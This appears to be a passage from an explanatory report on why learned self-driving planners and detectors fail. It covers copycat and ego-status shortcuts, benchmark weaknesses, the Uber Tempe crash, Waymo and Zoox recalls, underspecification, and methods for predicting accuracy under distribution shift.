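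They measured it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by counting the runs that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with more training data. They trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the one with 10 hours did best in most conditions. All 100 hours came from one simulated town, so the extra data added little variety, and a fleet that records many cities might not show the same decline. A change to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

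Applying more throttle isn't a solution by itself. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that it makes a planner less likely to get stuck but more likely to hit other cars, so they compare planners by the sum of the two failure rates.

Inertia is one case of the *copycat problem*, the name that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gave to a planner's tendency to repeat its previous action. Human driving changes little from one tenth of a second to the next, so repetition is nearly always a good prediction. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who comes into view. The expert brakes at once, while the copycat brakes late or not at all. A copycat does well on new recordings too, which distinguishes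 the problem from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones.

Removing past actions from a planner's input does not stop it from copying them. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that networks given several recent images commonly learn to infer the past actions from those images. Giving the network only a single image and the car's speed avoids this, but the inertia problem remains.

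In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested for copying on real recordings from Waymo's open dataset. They expanded 3,888 scenes to about 9,100 cases by adding other destinations the car could have reached from the same first second of driving, such as one that required a right turn where the driver had gone straight. An imitation planner got within two metres of the destination in 51 per cent of the original scenes but only 21 per cent of the larger set.

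Copying doesn't explain all of this drop, since the planner followed its most probable path regardless of the destination. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose whichever of its six candidate paths ended nearest the destination, the figure was 31 per cent. Turns and lane changes are also harder than driving straight. But even with the destination taken into account, the planner often had no usable path for a manoeuvre that its recent motion did not suggest.

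### Planning with the cameras blank

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mainly with open-loop tests on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings. An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded moment and measures how far its planned path is from the one the human drove, but the plan doesn't affect what happens next in the recording.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a small network with no camera input. It receives ego status (here speed, acceleration and yaw angle) and the navigation command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two widely cited planners that use cameras. The table gives averages over plans one, two and three seconds ahead. The last column gives the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road, a measure they introduced.

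| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the distance measure, the network without cameras matched or beat both planners. Blank images reduced VAD's object detection score to zero but moved its planned path only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's on average. Changing the speed input had a far larger effect. When Li and colleagues halved the speed and left the images unchanged, the error rose to 3.19 metres, and when they set it to 100 metres per second, VAD planned a path more than 200 metres off.

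Planners learn to rely on ego status (data on the car's own motion) mainly because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, where keeping the same speed and direction is nearly always right. Ego status is also enough to predict the manoeuvre in many of the other cases. If the driver has already begun to brake for a red light, a planner that cannot see the light can still predict the braking from the car's deceleration.

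The cameras still made a difference. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose by nearly two thirds, and its paths crossed the road edge about 50% more often. It is also reasonable for a planner to use the car's speed, which physically limits where the car can be a second later. The planner goes wrong when it treats the car's motion as a substitute for the reason behind it. Ego-MLP's score is evidence more about the test than about other planners, because it shows that a planner can score well without perceiving the road. The evidence that VAD in particular depends mostly on ego status comes from the blank-image experiment.

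### Why closed-loop tests reveal more

In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the planner drives and has to deal with the results. Such a test would catch the brake-light model, because the lamp comes on only if the model brakes. In a recording, the lamp comes on because the human braked, so the model can read the answer from the input in all but the first frame of each stop. Speed also reflects the planner's own decisions in a closed-loop test, rather than a competent driver's as in an open-loop test.

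Small errors also build up in a closed loop. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres towards the kerb has to plan its next move from a position that the recordings may hardly cover. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. Open-loop tests can also underrate a planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often penalise reasonable alternatives, such as passing a parked van slightly later than the human did.

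*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for planners that had undergone both open-loop and closed-loop testing. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a situation such as a car cutting in. The benchmark's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

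Across seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. With only seven planners, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, but distance was clearly a poor guide to which planner drove best.

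### How far newer benchmarks have corrected this

NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, was a direct response to the ego-status problem. It leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant velocity. It simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, rather than for distance from the human path. In the first version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

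Planners can no longer score well on NAVSIM by using the simplest shortcut. A network that uses only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100 on the first version, while the best camera-based planners score above 93. NAVSIM's ranking of planners is also more informative. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight planners. However, SafeDrive, a cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly.

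However, a planner can still score well without seeing the current scene if it has stored data from earlier drives. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the current view of a strong planner, DrivoR, with data from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. This data can show the road layout and perhaps that the place tends to be busy, but not where any car or pedestrian is now. The altered planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original with working cameras. On the second version of NAVSIM, in which other traffic reacts, it scored 45.0, compared with 46.7 for the original.

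It managed this partly by driving cautiously, which barely lowers the score over four seconds, and partly by using ego status. Löwens and colleagues examined cases where it stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, and in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. As with Ego-MLP, the result concerns the benchmark. It shows that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that planners with cameras respond to traffic, but not that they ignore it.

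On Bench2Drive, the same substitution cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7 and the share of successful routes from 30.5 to 9.5 per cent. The routes are longer, and each starts with the car standing still, so the initial speed carries no information. Closed-loop testing alone was not enough to produce a large gap. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark with mostly straight routes, the planner without a current view scored 32.2, against 36.4 with one. The gap was much wider on a third simulator, RealEngine, in tests with extra road users, where the scores were 28.1 and 53.8.

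Bench2Drive's scores can also be misleading. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that ignores every sensor, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On a commonly used subset of ten routes, it scored 48.57, close to VAD's 52.37 and UniAD's 53.42. The benchmark's comfort score mainly measured how long a car stood still (the correlation was 0.97 across eight planners), so a planner with the inertia problem would score well on comfort.

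They also found that the benchmark's standard controller often overrides a planner's steering and steers towards the route point instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off, VAD's score hardly changed, but UniAD's fell to 19.76 and UniAD completed no route successfully. Newer planners score well above 80 on the full set of routes, so Bench2Drive separates strong planners from weak ones, but its scores may still include help from the controller. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, UniAD perceives other road users and predicts their movements well, but the part that plans the path makes little use of this information.

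## What failures on public roads show

The experiments described so far used recordings and simulators, where a researcher can blank out the cameras and run the test again. After a failure on a public road, investigators have the car's logs, perhaps some video, and the company's account. This evidence usually shows what the system did in far more detail than why. None of the investigations and recall filings below identifies a spurious correlation as the cause, although two of the cases look as if they could involve one.

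Most of the US evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Recalling a robotaxi usually means updating its software, and the company that runs the fleet writes the recall report. The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway roadworks, as did Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in its filing on smoke. Some of these filings explain the defect elsewhere on the form.

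### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

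| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
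| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the perception software never classified her as a pedestrian. The prediction software made the error worse by discarding her past positions whenever her label changed. Without them, it could not work out from her movement that she was crossing, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane as traffic normally does.

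The planner also had faults. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown before hitting her at 39 mph.

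By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the limits Uber had set. It was 74 metres from the pedestrian when the software first predicted that she would travel along the next lane. A correct prediction at that point would have left enough room to stop, even with the wrong label.

According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The case closely resembles the invented classifier that missed every pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but the NTSB describes an omission by the designers and does not say that a network had learned the link from data. According to its report, the software could also predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, so it could apparently apply that label there.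 It is unknown which features the classifier used, or whether it would have recognised her without the bicycle.

Software was only part of the cause. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

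Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterward, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. This makes the prediction less dependent on the label, whatever caused the wrong label.

### The moon and the smoke

The Tesla case is a much clearer perception error, but there is much less evidence about it. In July 2021, Business Insider reported on a video in which Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The University of Central Florida page *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon* groups this error with mistakes over billboards and Burger King signs and attributes them to the general limits of computer vision. That may be right, but it does not identify which feature misled the network: the moon's colour, its round shape, its position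 above the road, or some combination. An engineer with access to the software could find out with counterfactual tests. The video alone does not show whether the network had learned a shortcut or could not make out enough detail.

Zoox's case is better documented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company describes an empty robotaxi that drove into heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had blocked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it out, and the emergency crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

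Zoox doesn't say that the missing cones were the problem, as they would be for the invented detector that relied on cones to find road workers. The car might have driven into the smoke with cones there as well. The company says only that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", so the car may have missed the smoke, or perceived it and carried on. In its summary of the recall, NHTSA (2026) says more specifically that the software may fail to detect heavy smoke. That would make this a perception error, perhaps caused simply by a lack of examples, since few recordings contain burning buildings. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. It recalled the software on 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

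Waymo's recall over flooded roads, by contrast, involved a planning error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company says that on faster roads its cars may detect a lane that could be too flooded to drive through, then slow down without stopping. Better recognition of water would not fix this error, because the cars had already detected the flooding.

### Closed freeway lanes

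Waymo's freeway failures may involve both kinds of error. The company describes them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks, five on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, some of which were meant to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

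According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error and the second is a perception error. Waymo does not say how much each contributed. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

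The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

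Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and filed a second closed-lane recall in November. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, but that figure appears in the earlier freeway recall report and may have been carried over from it. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

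(The other November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software for that one.)

Waymo changed how its cars handle closures in April and again in June, and cars entered closed lanes after each change. One possible reason is that closures vary a lot and each change dealt with only some layouts. Another is that the autumn events had a different cause from those in May. It is also impossible to tell whether the error became rarer after June without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

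### School buses, before and after the fix

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. Media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents by early December.

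In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explains in unusual detail why some of its cars stopped for school buses but then drove on. Its software already included features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

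On this account, the cars had detected the bus and were already stopping for it. The error arose in prediction and planning, because a change to one part of the system made an older, unchanged part behave badly. Such an error would be hard to find by testing each part separately.

Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It filed the recall on 10 December and said it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

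A lawyer for the Austin district wrote that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout had only just begun. But Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025), and the district's count had reached 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026).

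NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one of the later incidents in detail. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car on an Austin street was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The question suggests that the software had not identified the scene with confidence, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

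On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier remedy had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA will examine what caused those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

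A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the fix failed, because the periods before and after it differ greatly in length. About nine weeks passed between the faulty software's wide release and the completed fix, and another 50 before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose that NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after. The weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2, or to about 1.7 if 14 of the 50 weeks were school holidays. If the split were 5 and 95 instead, the weekly rate would have more than tripled. Both splits fit NHTSA's statement. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examines the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Growth in the fleet, or closer monitoring by school districts, would complicate the comparison further.

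The case shows that removing one cause of a behaviour may not end the behaviour. A car can pass a school bus because its software calculates that the car is in the way, because it does not recognise the bus's signals, or because a remote worker gives it wrong information, and all three look much the same on a bus camera. An engineer who fixes the first cause and then checks only for that cause could reasonably report success while incidents continue.

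The case is weaker evidence about repairing learned behaviour. Waymo describes the fix as a change in priorities and doesn't say whether it retrained a network, edited a rule or did both. No one has shown that the later incidents came from the same fault as the earlier ones. The case therefore doesn't show that a learned shortcut survived an attempt to remove it, or that retraining generally fails.

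### Safer on average, with unfamiliar mistakes

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats alongside the November recalls. In a December 2025 statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claimed "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92 per cent fewer. Both figures come from the company and are quoted without the mileage or method behind them, so they are hard to assess, even though Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles in total.

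Mileage matters because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers on comparable roads had one serious crash every 5 million miles, they would have 40 in 200 million miles, and a fleet with 95 per cent fewer would have two. Two more crashes would reduce the fleet's advantage to 90 per cent, which is still large. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have only two serious crashes, so a fleet with none might just have been lucky. Deaths are rarer still, so showing an advantage there takes far more driving.

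Robotaxi and human crash rates should be compared on the same mix of roads, preferably in the same cities, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Both rates should also use the same definition of a serious crash. Many minor collisions by human drivers go unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors can record every bump, so a comparison of minor crashes could make the fleet look worse than it is. Including drunk drivers in the human average makes the fleet look better than it would beside a sober, attentive driver. Whether to include them depends on which drivers the robotaxis replace.

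Even an accurate average can hide unusual errors. Suppose that human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, of which 19.9 come from familiar causes such as speeding, alcohol and distraction, and 0.1 from driving into a clearly closed lane. A self-driving fleet has 0.4 from the familiar causes and 0.6 from closed lanes. The fleet has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall, but six times as many of the kind that people rarely cause. Someone who sees one of its cars drive into a closed lane may well conclude that the company's safety figures are false, even though they can be accurate.

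Most of the errors in the recalls would not affect a crash rate, because they caused no collision. A car that passes a school bus while a child is waiting to cross adds nothing to the crash count unless it hits someone. For the same reason, the recalls do not show that the fleet crashes more often than human drivers do. Some Waymo incidents do count as crashes, including one in January 2026, when a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Both federal agencies opened investigations.

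Passing a school bus is also a less unusual mistake than it may seem. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers do the same before deciding on the recall.

Cars that run the same software are also likely to repeat a mistake in the same conditions, as seven Waymo cars did in the Bay Area on a single day. An average does not capture this difference from human drivers. When one driver misreads a closed lane, the next may well read it correctly. Shared software does make repairs faster. Waymo needed only about two weeks to update every affected car after the roadworks failures, though cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

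## Why training data, test scores and model review do not predict individual errors

A developer can look for such errors before the cars reach the road by examining the training data, the test scores and the model itself. Together these can indicate fairly well how often a system will fail, but they are much less useful for predicting which situations it will fail in, partly because many different models can fit the same data equally well.

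### Fifty networks with the same score

Suppose every road worker in a dataset wears a reflective vest and stands near cones. A detector that looks for vests and one that looks for cones would get the same test score, and nothing in the training data would favor either. When a crew works without cones after a storm, only the vest detector would find the workers.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The model it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and other random choices. With vests and cones, the scores are tied, so the result depends on chance. In the earlier pedestrian example, training favoured the crosswalk rule because it had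 the best score.

To see how much chance matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also repeated the final round of training 30 times for BiT, a larger pretrained network. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

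| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the pixelated results followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on distorted images, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped find one that handled distortion well.

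Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet ones. Each copy got about 24 per cent of the ordinary photographs wrong. Because the copies were equally accurate, the first can have been wrong and the second right on at most 8 per cent of these photographs. So of the photographs that one copy got wrong, the other got at least two thirds wrong too and up to a third right. A team that retrains its detector should expect most of the old errors to remain and some new ones to appear on images that the old version got right.

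These networks are old, and the distortions were severe. But the larger network still had the problem, and its copies varied more than those of ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast. The effect also appeared with a realistic change of equipment. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test set.

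### When test accuracy does carry over

Test scores are more informative than the 50 copies might suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks. It compared each model's accuracy on held-out data like its training data with its accuracy on data with a distribution shift. When one accuracy was plotted against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variation between models. For ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the first, it accounted for 99.6 per cent.

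The line is straightest after a conversion, Φ⁻¹, that turns each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this line for ImageNet-V2:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ 0.946 · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) − 0.309

For a network with a test accuracy of 76 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is 0.71. The formula gives 0.36, which converts back to 64 per cent. Anyone who knows the line can therefore predict a 12-point drop without running the network on the new photographs. The results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50 are consistent with this. The copies all have nearly the same test accuracy, so D'Amour and colleagues measured how widely models scatter around the trend at that one point.

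Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simplified setting. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction unrelated to the models being tested. With so many dimensions, that direction rarely matches the one a given model relies on, so all the models lose accuracy in the same regular way. Removing the cones is a different kind of shift because it changes a feature that one model depends on and another ignores.

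The line also does not hold for some real data. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models look for tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Among models with 95 per cent test accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95 per cent down to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line is common because most popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would break it. In those benchmarks, the new data differ from the training data, but the spurious correlations mostly still hold. When a shift reverses them, models with higher test scores can be less accurate on the new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues,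 2022) found such cases in several real datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause them.

A trend across a whole test set can also reverse within most of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays, then tested them on 71,433 images from another source. Across all of these images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the usual test. Within a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the usual test tended to do worse on most of the new images.

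They found that subset by searching for a negative correlation, which would produce one to some extent by chance, so they checked the subset on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subset was not simply a collection of hard cases. The size of such a subset depends on the data. In a collection of photographs and drawings of objects, only about 6 per cent of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

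*Shift & Drift* (2026) tests driving planners by adding random disturbances that push the car off its intended path. It reports that planners which do well in normal conditions often perform poorly under these disturbances, though one planner, trained by reinforcement learning, lost at most 8 per cent of its performance.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A fleet records far more images than people can label, so a developer would like to estimate accuracy in a new city from unlabelled recordings. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this using the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of the labelled test images. The method finds the confidence level that 90 per cent of those images exceed. If only 82 per cent of images from the new city exceed the same level,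 the estimated accuracy there is 82 per cent. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

Baek and colleagues instead measure how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between networks follows nearly the same line. A developer can fit the line to the agreement, then use it to convert a known test accuracy into an estimate for the new images. Where the pattern held, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points on average. On the tumour images, the pattern held for neither agreement nor accuracy, so a developer who checked agreement would at least have had a warning.

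Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The same unlabelled images are compatible with different correct labels, and therefore with different accuracies, unless the developer assumes something about what has changed.

The pedestrian classifier shows how estimating accuracy from average confidence can go wrong. Its confidence is 99.4 per cent when the crosswalk and body shape agree, and 68 per cent when they conflict. In the training data its confidence averages 95 per cent, the same as its accuracy. If only half of the pedestrians in a new city are at a crosswalk, and nothing else changes, the classifier misses half of the pedestrians and its accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent, but its average confidence falls only to 89 per cent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that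 such estimates for radar tend to be too high under distribution shift. It proposes a correction that compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training set.

Researchers have developed similar methods for the detectors that cars use. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) measures how much a detector's boxes change when some of its internal features are switched off. The method uses 500 labelled sets of vehicle images, made by altering ten original sets, to learn how to convert that measurement into an accuracy score. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a detector's overlapping candidate boxes match. *LanePerf* (2025) adapts several methods to lane detection. A conversion learned from altered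 images is reliable only if new roads affect the detector in much the same way as the alterations did.

These methods estimate an average over many images. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to predicting individual errors. The method alters a single image in several ways, runs the detector on each version, and scores how well the boxes match. In tests that included KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, the score agreed with standard measures that need labels more than 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can therefore use low scores to find images where the detector may be wrong. But the score should work best on errors that appear or disappear when the image changes slightly. If a detector needs cones to recognise a worker, and no version of the image has cones, it may miss the worker every time and so appear consistent.

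### Forecasts from scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how a model's error will fall as developers add data, parameters or computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, fitted one at Waymo using 447,000 hours of human driving. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how the car and other road users would move. The lowest loss they could reach with an amount of computing C followed the curve

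L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

where a, b and L∞ come from the fit. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, and the loss approaches a floor, L∞.

Baniodeh and colleagues then ran the models in closed-loop simulation. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell along a smooth curve as computing increased. This is stronger evidence for predictability than comparisons between published planners, which differ in many ways at once. However, the models received an existing description of the scene instead of camera images, so the curve is weak evidence about errors such as a missed road worker. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that confirming a power law for some of their measures would take a far wider range of computing.

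In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere (2025) trained the same network to plan paths from camera images, using ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the end of each planned path was from where the human driver had gone. They fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours and used them to forecast how much data would be needed to reach the lower errors they later measured. The forecasts underestimated the amount needed. For all manoeuvres together, the forecast was 4,793 hours for an error that actually required 8,192, and for turns alone it was 2,789.

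With the curve fitted to all ten datasets, a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. The requirement rises so steeply because the curve levels off only about 7 per cent below the error at 8,192 hours. That floor is specific to this network. A larger network matched its best result with about 3,000 hours.

In closed-loop tests on two simulated motorway routes, the improvement stopped much earlier, at 256 hours of training data. Beyond that, the cars still left the road about once per kilometre, and enlarging the network did not help. This may be because the simulator's images looked too different from real ones, although training on altered images made no difference either. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that closed-loop gains slowed after about 8,000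 training scenes for planners that output a single path, but not for a diffusion planner, which learns a range of possible paths.

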